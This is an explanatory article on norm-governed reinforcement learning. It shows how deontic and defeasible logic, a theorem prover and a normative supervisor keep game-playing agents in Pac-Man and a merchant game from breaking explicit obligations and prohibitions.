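# Norm-governed reinforcement learning agents: how explicit obligations and prohibitions constrain a game-playing agent

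## The learning agent, the games and the language of norms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The method works well for games, robots and traffic control, but the agent also learns to break rules when doing so brings more reward. Norm-governed reinforcement learning tries to prevent this with norms, written rules that define what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Researchers keep these rules in a norm base, separate from what the agent has learned, so that a person can read them, check the agent's conduct against them and change them.

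Logicians express such rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. In its modern form it dates from Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951, but for a long time it had little to do with learning agents. In the TU Wien dissertation *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) reviewed earlier attempts at "ethical" reinforcement learning and found that they mostly handled small sets of obligations and prohibitions that never conflicted.

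Much of the experimental work since then comes from the same group in Vienna, and most of it uses two small games. Games have a numerical measure of success, and the experimenter can design the maze or map so that norms conflict with winning or with each other. But games are far simpler than any street or hospital, a limitation that Neufeld concedes.

### Learning from reward

Researchers model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a numerical reward R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

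A policy is the agent's mapping from situations to actions. To compare two policies one has to set rewards now against rewards later, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes the exchange rate. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. With γ = 0.9, a prize of 200 points five steps away counts as 200 × 0.9⁵, or about 118 points. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of this total if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy has no further planning to do, because in every state it can take the action with the highest one.

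At the start the agent has no accurate Q-values, and usually no knowledge of the probabilities either. Q-learning, a method that Watkins introduced in 1989, builds the estimates from experience. After each move the agent applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The term in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate, based on the latest move, and the old one. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate.

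Suppose that α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and that Pac-Man stands just south of a ghost it can eat, with an estimate of 40 for moving north. It moves north, gains 200 points for the ghost, loses 1 for the step, and arrives in a state where the best action has an estimate of 50. The value calculated from this move is 199 + 0.9 × 50 = 244, which is 204 above the old estimate. The estimate rises by a tenth of that gap, from 40 to 60.4. If the same thing happens again, it rises to about 78.8. With some repetition, the agent learns from the points to hunt ghosts, without being told to.

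The agent also has to try moves that look bad, or it would never discover that some of them are good. A common method is to play a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise.

In a small game the agent can store one Q-value for every pair of state and action. A full Pac-Man maze rules this out: 97 pellets, each eaten or not, allow up to 1.6 × 10²⁹ patterns before anyone counts the positions of the ghosts. Neufeld therefore computes Q-values there as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet and the number of ghosts one step away, and the agent learns the weights. (Later agents use neural networks for the same job.)

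The choice of features strongly affects whether an agent appears to follow norms. When Neufeld gave the agent a single feature for all nearby ghosts, dangerous or edible, it learned to avoid ghosts altogether, a policy Neufeld called "safe". With separate features for the two kinds, it learned to chase the edible ones, and under this "hungry" policy it ate an average of 0.87 blue and 0.87 orange ghosts per game. So an agent can appear to obey a rule against eating ghosts only because it cannot distinguish those it could profitably eat from those that would kill it. The safe agent's weights contain no such rule that could be cited to explain why it kept away.

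### Pac-Man

The player steers Pac-Man through a maze and tries to eat every food pellet while ghosts wander about. At each step, Pac-Man can go north, south, east or west, or stop. Touching a ghost normally loses the game. When Pac-Man eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them. An eaten ghost returns to the box in the centre and is dangerous again.

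| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a food pellet | +10 |
| Each step | −1 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Winning, by eating all the food | +500 |
| Losing, by running into a ghost that is not scared | −500 |

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used Pac-Man to test constrained behaviour by adding a rule that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, reused the layout, a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that move at random. They called the game with this rule "vegan" Pac-Man.

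The maximum score in this maze is about 2170. The pellets bring 970 points and the win 500. With two power pellets, Pac-Man can eat each of the two ghosts at most twice, for another 800. Clearing the maze takes at least about 100 steps, and each step loses a point. Without eating ghosts, the maximum drops to 1370. A perfect player who follows the vegan norm therefore gives up 800 points, more than a third of the total, which makes the norm a reasonable test of whether an agent will obey despite a strong incentive not to. The purely reward-seeking agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained averaged 1675.86 points over 100 games and came close to the maximum in its best one, with 2144.

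They did not give the agent the constraint as a written norm, however. The agent saw 100 demonstrations of play that avoided ghosts, inferred from them a reward function that heavily penalised eating ghosts, and learned a policy from that function. The policy averaged 1268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, so its behaviour was close to what was wanted. The 2022 paper objects that the reasoning stays implicit, since the agent offers no justification for its moves, and that it is unclear how transparent the method would remain with a more complicated set of norms.

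Scores from different papers are comparable only when the maze is the same. Neufeld also uses a small maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost and 11 pellets, where the maximum score is 799, or 599 if the agent doesn't eat the ghost. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 pellets and a maximum score of 1795.

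### The Travelling Merchant

In the other game, a merchant crosses a forest, collecting resources to sell at a market on the far side. Trees yield wood and rocks yield ore. In Neufeld's 2023 version, the merchant extracts a resource and picks it up in separate actions. It also cannot step straight back into the cell it just left, so it has to keep going whatever lies ahead. The agent earns rewards for gathering resources and for delivering them.

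Some cells are dangerous because bandits attack the merchant there. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means unloading its goods for the bandits. It can also try to escape, but this always fails in the published experiments. Negotiating is an odd choice for an agent that only maximizes reward, since fighting works just as well without any loss, so experimenters often make negotiation obligatory.

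Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, simplified collecting to a single action, penalised unloading anywhere but at the market, and added a sunset, which allows for deadlines such as an obligation to reach the market before dark. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps several rewards separate instead of adding them up from the start.) On one of their maps, the only route to the market passes through a dangerous cell, so a merchant who must avoid danger and arrive by sunset cannot do both.

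Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, so an experimenter needs many games to see how often the agent breaks a norm. Neufeld's merchant game is deterministic, so a trained policy produces the same journey every time and one run shows everything it does. This makes the game useful for checking whether an agent has the logic of a norm right, but less useful for estimating how reliable a method would be in an unpredictable setting.

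### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic puts an operator in front of a statement. O(p) means that p is obligatory and F(p) that p is forbidden. Forbidding something is the same as obliging its absence, which gives the definition

F(p) = O(¬p)

where ¬p means "not p". The vegan norm is F(eat ghost), or equally O(¬eat ghost).

There are two kinds of permission. Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, written P(p) = ¬O(¬p). For example, Pac-Man may stand still because no norm prohibits it. Strong permission is an explicit statement that something is allowed, and it acts as an exception to a prohibition that would otherwise apply. As late as 2012, *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* found hardly any work on how a computer should reason with the different types of permission.

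The distinction between weak and strong permission matters for "vegetarian" Pac-Man, who may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. Neufeld gives two ways to write these norms. One narrows the ban so that it no longer covers orange ghosts, which makes eating them weakly permitted. The other keeps the ban on eating any ghost and adds a strong permission to eat orange ones. Both should produce the same behaviour in the game until somebody adds another general ban that covers orange ghosts. The weak permission then disappears, because it was only the absence of a ban, while the strong permission remains as an exception unless the new ban explicitly outranks it. Representing this requires a logic in which a rule can hold in general and still be overridden, so the Viennese group uses defeasible deontic logic.

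Most norms apply only under some condition. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q holds. In Neufeld's example, locking the door is obligatory at night. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on the same problem, has useful terms for describing such norms. A norm is activated when its condition follows from what the agent knows, and defeated when an exception applies. It is violated if it is active and undefeated but p does not hold. Leaving the door unlocked therefore violates the norm only at night, and only if no exception applies.

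Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are called regulative norms because they regulate what an agent does. On their own they are of little use to a game-playing program, because they can refer to acts that are not among its actions. A norm might prohibit eating ghosts, for example, but Pac-Man's only actions are north, south, east, west and stop. Constitutive norms connect the two by defining when one thing counts as another. When a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it. In another game, unloading counts as negotiating when bandits are attacking. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who distinguished brute facts, such as the position of the magnetic pole, from institutional facts, which exist only within human institutions.

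Leaving out a constitutive norm can cause a violation to go undetected. Suppose a hospital forbids violating patient privacy, and an agent opens a certain file. The prohibition does not mention files, so it does not by itself imply that the agent violated it. If the norm base also contains the constitutive norm that opening this file counts as violating patient privacy, the violation follows, along with an explanation of what was wrong.

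Constitutive norms can also form chains. In one of Neufeld's variants, the only regulative norm is that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Eating a ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. The intended behaviour is the same as vegan Pac-Man's, but someone watching the game could hardly guess the norm.

### Norms and limits

The ban on eating ghosts differs from a wall in the maze, which no policy can move Pac-Man through. Pac-Man can eat a ghost despite the ban, and doing so earns 200 points.

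The same difference exists in logic. Deontic logic developed by analogy with the logic of necessity and possibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists among the usual assumptions about necessity that whatever is necessary is true. This principle does not hold for obligation. A violation occurs when p is obligatory, written O(p), but false, written ¬p. A formal language that treats O(p) and ¬p as contradictory cannot describe an agent that has done wrong, so it cannot guide the agent afterwards either.

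Norms can also override one another. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who must not speed but whose child is dying in the back seat. The obligation to hurry overrides the prohibition, so the driver does nothing wrong by speeding. Norms can conflict indirectly too, as when someone is obliged to be at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same hour. Without a ranking or some other way to decide, the agent has no compliant option. A single norm can cause the same problem. Vegan Pac-Man sometimes finds itself in a corridor with scared ghosts on both sides, where every available move, including standing still, may lead to eating one. Neufeld calls this a normative deadlock. A program that reasons about norms can still look for the least bad move in this situation, whereas one that simply ruled out every move that might break the norm would have no moves left.

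Finally, breaking one norm can bring another into force. The merchant must stay out of dangerous cells, but if it enters one and bandits attack, it must negotiate. This kind of rule is called a contrary-to-duty obligation, and such rules have troubled logicians for decades. Limits have no equivalent, because it makes no sense to say what Pac-Man should do after walking through a wall.

### Where a norm can act

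A game-playing reinforcement learning agent has a list of available moves, a policy that picks one, and, during training, a reward that shapes the policy. A norm can constrain the agent through any of these three.

Filtering the moves does not change the learned policy. At every step a normative supervisor, a module that reasons from the norm base, works out which moves comply and passes only those to the policy. If Pac-Man's Q-values are 60.4 for north, 31 for east and 12 for south, and moving north counts as eating a ghost, the supervisor removes north and the policy takes east. If no move complies, the supervisor in the 2022 paper by Neufeld and colleagues passes on those that break the fewest norms. The experimenter can swap the norm base without retraining the agent. But the Q-values still come from a game in which ghosts are worth 200 points, so a hungry agent keeps approaching them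 until the filter stops it.

A designer can also apply norms after training, by finding the agent's decisions that lead to violations and changing as few of them as possible. Adam and Eiter proposed such "policy fixes" in 2025. The repair has to account for a whole course of action, so it needs an abstract model of the environment, which the filter does not. Neufeld and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that the method also handles only obligations that apply continuously, which excludes a duty to do something before a deadline.

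The remaining option is to change the reward so that the agent loses points during training whenever it violates a norm. In the earlier example, the update raised the value of eating the ghost from 40 to 60.4. With a penalty of 300 points, the same move gives a target value of −101 + 45 = −56, and the estimate falls from 40 to 30.4. With a penalty of 100, the estimate still rises to 50.4, so the agent still learns to eat ghosts, but more slowly. The norm changes the final behaviour only if the penalty outweighs what the violation earns.

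Noothigattu and colleagues found that a small change in the weight given to a constraint could change behaviour abruptly in a related set-up, where a switch chose at each step between a policy that sought reward and one that avoided eating ghosts. The weight, λ, set how much the constraint counted in training the switch. At values up to 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. Learning from penalties does let an agent plan around a norm well in advance, instead of running into it at the last step, but in the simplest form of the method the agent must be retrained whenever the norms change.

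## Translating a ban on entering a region into a ban on a move

A normative supervisor can remove a move only if it can work out that the move would break a norm. At each step, the Pac-Man supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. Nothing in this data refers to danger, and entering is not one of Pac-Man's five actions, so a norm such as "do not enter danger" must be translated into a ban on particular moves.

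Neufeld and colleagues added a norm of this kind because their ban on eating ghosts applied only to ghosts that were already scared. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3), meaning column 2 and row 3, with rows counted northwards. A power pellet is one cell north, at (2,4), and a blue ghost that is not scared is at (2,5). If Pac-Man and the ghost both move onto the pellet, the game makes the ghost scared before it settles who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. The ban did not apply, because the ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose the move. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), their first paper on the supervisor, compares this to an agent that acts unethically because it "has no way of recognizing" that it is doing so. To close the gap, they marked such places as dangerous and forbade Pac-Man to enter them.

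### Defeasible deontic logic

The supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic. *Houdini (unchained)* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) explains the parts of the underlying logic using the example of a cat called Sylvester.

| Part | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | a | Sylvester is a cat |
| Strict rule | a → b | Every cat is a mammal |
| Defeasible rule | a ⇒ b | Cats typically eat birds |
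| Defeater | a ⇝ ¬b | A cat that has just fed might not eat birds |
| Superiority relation | r > s | The rule that domestic cats don't eat birds overrides the rule that cats do |

A strict rule has no exceptions, whereas a defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless there is evidence against it. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. For example, if Sylvester has just fed, we can no longer conclude that he eats birds, but we can't conclude that he doesn't either.

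The deontic version labels each arrow C or O. C marks a constitutive rule, whose conclusion is about what is the case, and O marks a regulative rule, whose conclusion is an obligation. So a ⇒O b means that b is obligatory when a holds, unless something defeats the rule, and a ⇒O ¬b bans b under the same conditions. A defeasible theory is a set of facts and rules, together with a ranking of the rules.

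Proving that p is obligatory takes three phases:

1. Find an argument for it, meaning a strict or defeasible regulative rule that has p as its conclusion and whose conditions all hold.
2. Collect the counter-arguments, meaning every regulative rule for ¬p, including defeaters.
3. Rebut each counter-argument, either by showing that one of its conditions fails or by finding a rule for p that applies and outranks it.

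The rule that outranks a counter-argument need not be the one that supplied the original argument, but the proof fails if any counter-argument remains undefeated.

This makes the logic cautious when rules conflict. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* gives the example of a park where one rule bans vehicles from entering and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If the two rules are unranked, each blocks the other's conclusion, and neither obligation follows. An ambulance driver is then free to enter or stay out, but only in the weak sense that no ban on either can be proved. If the legislator ranks the emergency rule higher, the driver must enter.

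SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover, carries out this kind of proof automatically. Lam and Governatori presented it in 2009 in *The making of SPINdle*. It can handle theories with over a million rules, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the theory. In the Pac-Man tests by Neufeld and colleagues with the ban on eating ghosts, the theory rarely exceeded 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to draw its conclusions, with a maximum of 97. Cristani and colleagues built a newer reasoner, Houdini, first for the plain logic, and *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*, by Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues, describes it as a reasoner for the deontic version.

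### From coordinates to a ban on north

Two translators prepare the theory for SPINdle. The front-end translator turns game data into facts, and the back-end translator turns the norm base into rules.

In the example, the front end produces two facts, pacman(2,3) and ghost(2,5). It would add scared(ghost) if the ghost were scared. It leaves out the walls because the game has already removed blocked moves from the list, and it leaves out the food because no norm refers to it.

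With the same coordinates filled in, the back end produces these rules for the 2022 version of the norm:

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| avoid | ⇒O ¬enterDanger | Pac-Man must not enter danger |
| danger-north | pacman(2,3) →C dangerNorth | When Pac-Man is at (2,3), danger lies to the north |
| ghost-near | ghost(2,5) →C ghostNearDanger | A ghost at (2,5) is near the danger |
| no-north | dangerNorth, ghostNearDanger, O(¬enterDanger) ⇒O ¬North | If danger lies to the north, a ghost is near it and entering is forbidden, then moving north is forbidden |

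Of the four rules, only "avoid" is a norm a person would recognise. It has no conditions on the left of the arrow, so it applies everywhere in the maze. The other three connect it to the game.

SPINdle starts from the facts. The strict rules danger-north and ghost-near establish that danger lies to the north and that a ghost is near it. The rule "avoid" is an argument for the obligation not to enter danger. Only a rule that obliges or permits Pac-Man to enter could be a counter-argument, and the theory contains none, so the obligation holds. All three conditions of no-north now hold, which gives an argument for O(¬North), the ban on moving north. No rule obliges or permits a move north, so there is no counter-argument and SPINdle concludes O(¬North).

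No such chain leads to a ban on south, east, west or stop, so these moves are weakly permitted and the supervisor lets the policy choose among them.

When Pac-Man moves to a new cell, the back end drops the rules about (2,3) and generates the rules for that cell. Neufeld does not write them all out in advance because SPINdle slows down as the number of rules grows, and because a theory full of unused rules is harder for a person to follow.

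### Why "north counts as entering" has to be turned round

The rule no-north is a strange way to express a simple idea. The obvious constitutive rule would be

dangerNorth, North →C enterDanger

or "when danger lies to the north, moving north counts as entering it". Together with "avoid", this looks as if it should be enough to forbid north.

A ban on entering danger does not by itself forbid the move north that would take Pac-Man there, because a rule in defeasible logic works only from left to right. The rule that moving north means entering danger does not apply before Pac-Man moves, since North is not yet among the facts. Ordinary logic would also allow reasoning backwards, from not entering danger to not moving north, but defeasible logic does not. SPINdle would derive that entering danger is forbidden but nothing about moving north, so the supervisor would allow the move.

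The designer therefore has to write the step from the ban on entering back to the ban on the move into the norm base. In no-north, the ban on entering is one of the conditions and the ban on moving north is the conclusion. Neufeld and colleagues justified this in 2021 with the example that if moving north counts as eating a ghost, a ban on eating the ghost implies a ban on moving north.

Reversing the rules does not work for obligations to do something. Suppose the region covers both (2,4) and (3,3), so that Pac-Man can enter it from (2,3) by going north or east. A ban on entering has to rule out both moves, as the reversed rules do, but an obligation to enter requires only one of them. If the designer added the rule O(enterDanger) ⇒O North and a matching rule for east, both moves would become obligatory. Pac-Man can make only one move at a time, so the back end in Neufeld's dissertation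 adds rules under which an obligation to take one action forbids all the others. North and east would then each be both obligatory and forbidden. Neufeld concludes that this reversal is wrong, and that some combinations of obligations and constitutive norms do not fit this way of reasoning.

The dissertation also offers a second method, which keeps the constitutive rule in its natural direction. The supervisor adds each available move to the theory in turn, as if Pac-Man had already made it, and checks whether anything obligatory then fails to hold. With North added, the rule "moving north counts as entering" applies, and the result contradicts the obligation to stay out. The method also handles the obligation to enter, which north and east satisfy but south does not.

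However, the designer now has to add a default rule, ⇒C ¬enterDanger, so that Pac-Man counts as staying out unless there is proof that it enters. Without this rule, even a move south would break the norm, because nothing would establish that Pac-Man had stayed out. The method is also slower, because SPINdle has to run once for every available move, whereas before it ran only once per step if a compliant move existed. Neufeld uses the method for the merchant game, where the norm base has four rules, one for each direction, of the form "if danger lies to the north, moving north counts as entering danger". That game labels each state with the direction of any nearby danger, so the norm base needs no rules about coordinates.

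### With and without a ghost nearby

Under the rules above, the ban on north depends on where the ghost is. If the ghost moves to (9,9), the back end no longer produces ghost-near, so one of the conditions for no-north is not met and Pac-Man may take the pellet. This fits the norm's purpose, because the accident with the power pellet can happen only if a ghost is close enough to reach the same cell. Neufeld and colleagues used this conditional ban for vegetarian Pac-Man.

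For vegan Pac-Man they also tried an unconditional ban. The idea was to prevent Pac-Man from eating ghosts by keeping it away from the power pellets, so that the ghosts never became scared. The position of the ghosts no longer matters, and the condition disappears from the rule:

dangerNorth, O(¬enterDanger) ⇒O ¬North

Pac-Man is now forbidden to move north from (2,3) whether the ghost is at (2,5) or (9,9). In the "cautious" version, the dangerous cells are those that hold the power pellets. In the "over-cautious" version, they are the 3 by 4 regions around the power pellets. The food in those regions is then off limits too, so Pac-Man cannot win if it obeys.

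All of these versions share the regulative norm that Pac-Man must not enter danger. They differ only in their constitutive rules, so a person who read only the regulative norm could not tell whether a norm base closes a rare loophole or makes the game unwinnable.

Another difference between versions is easier to miss. The 2021 paper wrote the conditional rule without the ban itself among the conditions:

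dangerNorth, ghostNearDanger ⇒O ¬North

In the example, this forbids the same move. But the ban on north no longer depends on "avoid", so deleting "avoid" from the norm base would leave north forbidden. The 2022 version doesn't have this problem because it includes O(¬enterDanger) as a condition.

### The ban on eating ghosts

The vegan norm has the same structure. The regulative rule is ⇒O ¬eatGhost, and the rule that connects it to a move north is

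scared(ghost), ghostInNorthRange, O(¬eatGhost) ⇒O ¬North

This norm is harder to translate because the ghost moves too. Pac-Man's move alone determines whether it enters a fixed region, but whether it eats a ghost also depends on where the ghost goes next, which Pac-Man cannot know. Neufeld and colleagues chose a cautious reading, under which a move breaks the norm if it could reasonably lead to eating a ghost.

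To apply this reading, the designer checks whether a ghost is in the cell Pac-Man would enter or one step from it. From (2,3), a move north leads to (2,4). A scared ghost at (2,5) could step south into the same cell, so north is forbidden. A ghost at (1,4) or (3,4) has the same effect. The ghost at (2,5) may move elsewhere, in which case the ban rules out a harmless move.

Each of the five actions, including stop, needs its own range because each leads to a different cell. If the scared ghost is at (2,4), directly north of Pac-Man, the rules forbid north, and they also forbid stop because the ghost could move into Pac-Man's cell. South, east and west are still available because they lead to cells at least two steps from the ghost.

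The back end generates these range rules as it goes along because there could be so many of them. The maze has 220 cells, including walls. With five actions per cell and five ghost positions per action, a complete list could contain 5,500 rules for each ghost.

### Adding a permission

Now suppose that the designer wants to let Pac-Man enter danger when only one food pellet is left. The permission is a defeater:

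lastPellet ⇝O enterDanger

When only the last pellet remains, SPINdle goes through the three phases again. The rule "avoid" still provides an argument for the obligation to stay out, but the defeater now applies as a counter-argument, and no stronger rule rebuts it. The proof of O(¬enterDanger) therefore fails. The rule no-north has that obligation as a condition, so the ban on moving north lapses too. Pac-Man may now enter the region but is not obliged to, because a defeater cannot establish a conclusion.

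Under the 2021 version of the rule for north, the permission would lift the ban on entering but not the ban on moving north, so Pac-Man would still have no permitted way to enter. The permission would also have no effect if "avoid" were a strict rule. Neufeld and colleagues wrote their norms as defeasible rules from the start, even those without exceptions, so that they could add exceptions later.

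Writing the permission as an ordinary rule for an obligation that competes with the ban gives the wrong result. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* shows this with a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that does not apply where a sign permits them. If the sign creates an obligation to turn and neither rule outranks the other, the driver gets only a weak permission. If the sign's rule ranks higher, the driver is obliged to make a U-turn, although the sign was only meant to permit one.

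A defeater alone produces no conclusion, so no other rule can build on it. Neufeld encountered this problem with a merchant that may pick up wood if it has none, and may cut wood from a tree whenever it may pick wood up. The back end therefore translates a permission into two rules, one that establishes the permission as a conclusion other rules can use and a defeater that blocks the ban.

A permission can also cover only one way of doing what a ban forbids. In another of Neufeld's examples, proceeding at a red light is forbidden, but turning right, which counts as proceeding, is permitted when it is safe. The turned-round rules handle this case, because the supervisor checks only for bans on particular moves, and the permission blocks the ban on turning right. If the supervisor instead tries out each move, turning right still counts as proceeding and still breaks the norm. Neufeld then has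 to add a further defeater so that SPINdle does not treat the permitted move as performed when it checks for violations.

### What a person has to supply

The translators insert the coordinates and generate the rules for the current cell, but a person has to design the templates they fill in. For "do not enter danger", that person has to decide which cells are dangerous, whether a ghost's position matters and, if so, how close it has to be. They also have to write the rules for each action, reverse the constitutive rules and rank any conflicting norms. Neufeld acknowledges that the method with reversed rules needs "significant preprocessing" of the norm base, and that this relies partly on practical judgement, with no general guarantee that the result will catch every violation.

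These patterns are easy to get wrong. In the 2021 paper, a ghost is in the northern range if it is at most one step from the cell north of Pac-Man. In the 2022 paper, the distance is one step. Taken literally, the later definition excludes even a ghost in the cell Pac-Man is about to enter. This may be only a slip in the text, but the same slip in the norm base would be serious, because the ban would not cover moving directly into a ghost.

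As in the hospital example, a violation goes undetected if a constitutive rule is missing. If danger-north is removed from the rules for (2,3), SPINdle still proves that Pac-Man must not enter danger, so the norm appears to be in force. But it can no longer prove that danger lies to the north, so it derives no ban on north, and Pac-Man walks in. The supervisor doesn't report the violation, because it files a report only when it finds no compliant move, and here it has found several.

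The gap with the power pellet was of this kind. Neufeld and colleagues noticed it because Pac-Man had eaten a blue ghost and there was no matching report. They could compare the two because the game itself counts the ghosts that Pac-Man eats. It doesn't count entries into danger, since the dangerous cells exist only in the norm base, so a missing rule about danger would be much harder to discover.

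## Filtering moves during play

Once SPINdle has determined which moves are forbidden, the supervisor has to turn those conclusions into a choice for the agent. Neufeld and colleagues placed the supervisor in the control loop of a trained agent, between the localisation module, which reports the state of the game, and the policy. Neufeld calls this method "online compliance checking".

### One time step

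In the earlier case, Pac-Man is at (2,3) under the vegan norm, with a scared ghost directly north at (2,4). We assume there are no walls around Pac-Man. Its Q-values are 60.4 for north, 31 for east, 20 for west, 12 for south and 8 for stop.

1. The localisation module sends the supervisor the state and the five available moves.
2. The front-end translator produces the facts pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4) and scared(ghost).
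3. The back-end translator adds the ban on eating ghosts and the range rules for (2,3), which completes the theory for this step.
4. SPINdle runs once and proves O(¬North) and O(¬Stop).
5. The supervisor removes north and stop from the list and passes on east, west and south.
6. The policy takes east, which has the highest Q-value of the three.

Without the supervisor, Pac-Man would have gone north and eaten the ghost. If east had already had the highest Q-value, the supervisor would not have changed the move.

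The supervisor builds a new theory at every step, so it needs a way to carry earlier events forward when a norm depends on them. For norm bases in which eating one ghost lifts the ban on eating others, Neufeld and colleagues added persistent facts. Once the supervisor has recorded that Pac-Man ate a blue ghost, it includes that fact in every theory it builds for the rest of the game.

The supervisor needs only the current state and the norm base, whereas a shield, a related kind of filter, also requires a model of the environment. As a result, the supervisor rules out only moves that break a norm immediately. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route crosses a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance and makes it find another route. If the road leading there is one-way,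 the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. A planner that took the norms into account would have avoided that road.

### Compliant moves or none

The dissertation gives the removal step as a short algorithm:

```
legal ← available moves
conclusions ← run SPINdle on the theory
for each available move a:
    if the conclusions include O(¬a):
        remove a from legal
return legal
```

The algorithm also handles obligations to make a particular move. If a norm obliges Pac-Man to go north, the rules that allow only one move at a time prohibit the other four, so north is the only permitted move.

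Neufeld proves that the algorithm returns either a set of compliant moves or an empty set. A compliant set must be non-empty, contain only available moves, contain no move that violates the norms, and never require two incompatible moves at once. The algorithm only removes moves from the available ones, so it cannot introduce an unavailable one. It removes every move that SPINdle can prove to be forbidden. Each option is a single move, so it cannot conflict with itself.

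The proof is short because it counts a move as compliant whenever SPINdle cannot prove that the move is banned. The guarantee therefore covers only what the theory describes, and it would still hold in the earlier example, where a missing rule let Pac-Man walk into danger.

### When every move is forbidden

Neufeld and colleagues identify two situations in which the algorithm returns an empty set under the vegan norm. Either Pac-Man is in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side, or it is in a dead end with a scared ghost blocking the only way out. They argue that there are no others because two ghosts cannot block three or more exits. This is true in narrow corridors, but where the maze has an open two-by-two block of cells, a ghost diagonally across from Pac-Man is one step from two of the cells Pac-Man could enter and blocks both, so two ghosts can close off three exits.

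The supervisor must still return something, so it looks for the "lesser evil". For each available move a, it adds the fact O(a) to the theory, as if that move were obligatory. A fact overrides any defeasible rule that contradicts it, so every rule that forbids a is now defeated. SPINdle keeps a log that classifies each rule as applied, defeated or discarded, where "discarded" means that the rule's conditions do not hold. The supervisor ignores SPINdle's conclusions and uses this log to compute

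score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

It passes all the moves with the highest score to the policy, which chooses among them by Q-value.

For example, Pac-Man might be at (5,3) in a corridor that runs from west to east, with a scared blue ghost at (4,3) and a scared orange ghost at (6,3). Pac-Man can go west, go east or stop. The norm base has a separate ban for each ghost, and together with the range rules these produce four bans on moves. West and stop are forbidden because of the blue ghost, and east and stop because of the orange ghost, so no compliant move is left.

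| Move assumed obligatory | Bans applied | Bans defeated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| East | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The table leaves out rules that apply whichever move the supervisor assumes, because they add the same amount to every score. West and east tie, so the policy takes the one with the higher Q-value.

Going west or east may not be the lesser evil, because either move takes Pac-Man into a cell where there is already a ghost. If Pac-Man stops, it eats a ghost only if one moves into its cell. Stopping still scores worst because two bans cover it, and a ban counts the same however likely the violation is.

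The procedure also lets the supervisor apply contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They tested it on a situation from an actual game, with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the north-west. Every available move broke the ban on eating ghosts, but moving east or west also broke the new rule, so the supervisor recommended only stop. The condition "Pac-Man eats a ghost" would never hold unless the theory treated an assumed move as one that has happened, so the dissertation adds a rule that does this.

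### What the score counts

If N bans apply in a situation and d of them forbid a move, that move's score is (N − d) − d, or N − 2d. The move that breaks the fewest bans therefore scores highest. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the principle of preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The Indian philosopher Kumārila discussed this principle in the seventh century as a way to resolve conflicts between Vedic commands.

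However, the number of bans depends on how the designer words the norms. Suppose the designer replaces "do not eat the blue ghost" with two norms, "do not kill the blue ghost" and "do not swallow the blue ghost", and specifies that eating it counts as both. The new norm base forbids exactly the same behaviour, but in the corridor the blue ghost now leads to two bans on west and two on stop, bringing the total to six. West scores 4 − 2 = 2, east scores 5 − 1 = 4 and stop scores 3 − 3 = 0. East's higher score breaks the tie, so Pac-Man has to eat the orange ghost.

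Neufeld uses this effect deliberately. SPINdle's superiority relation ranks only rules that directly contradict each other, so it cannot rank two obligations that happen to be impossible to fulfil together. Neufeld therefore enters the more important norm twice, so that violating it counts as two violations. The copy does not change what SPINdle can prove, so someone tidying up the norm base could easily delete it as redundant. Duplication also doesn't create a strict ranking, because violating three lesser norms still counts as worse than violating a norm entered twice.

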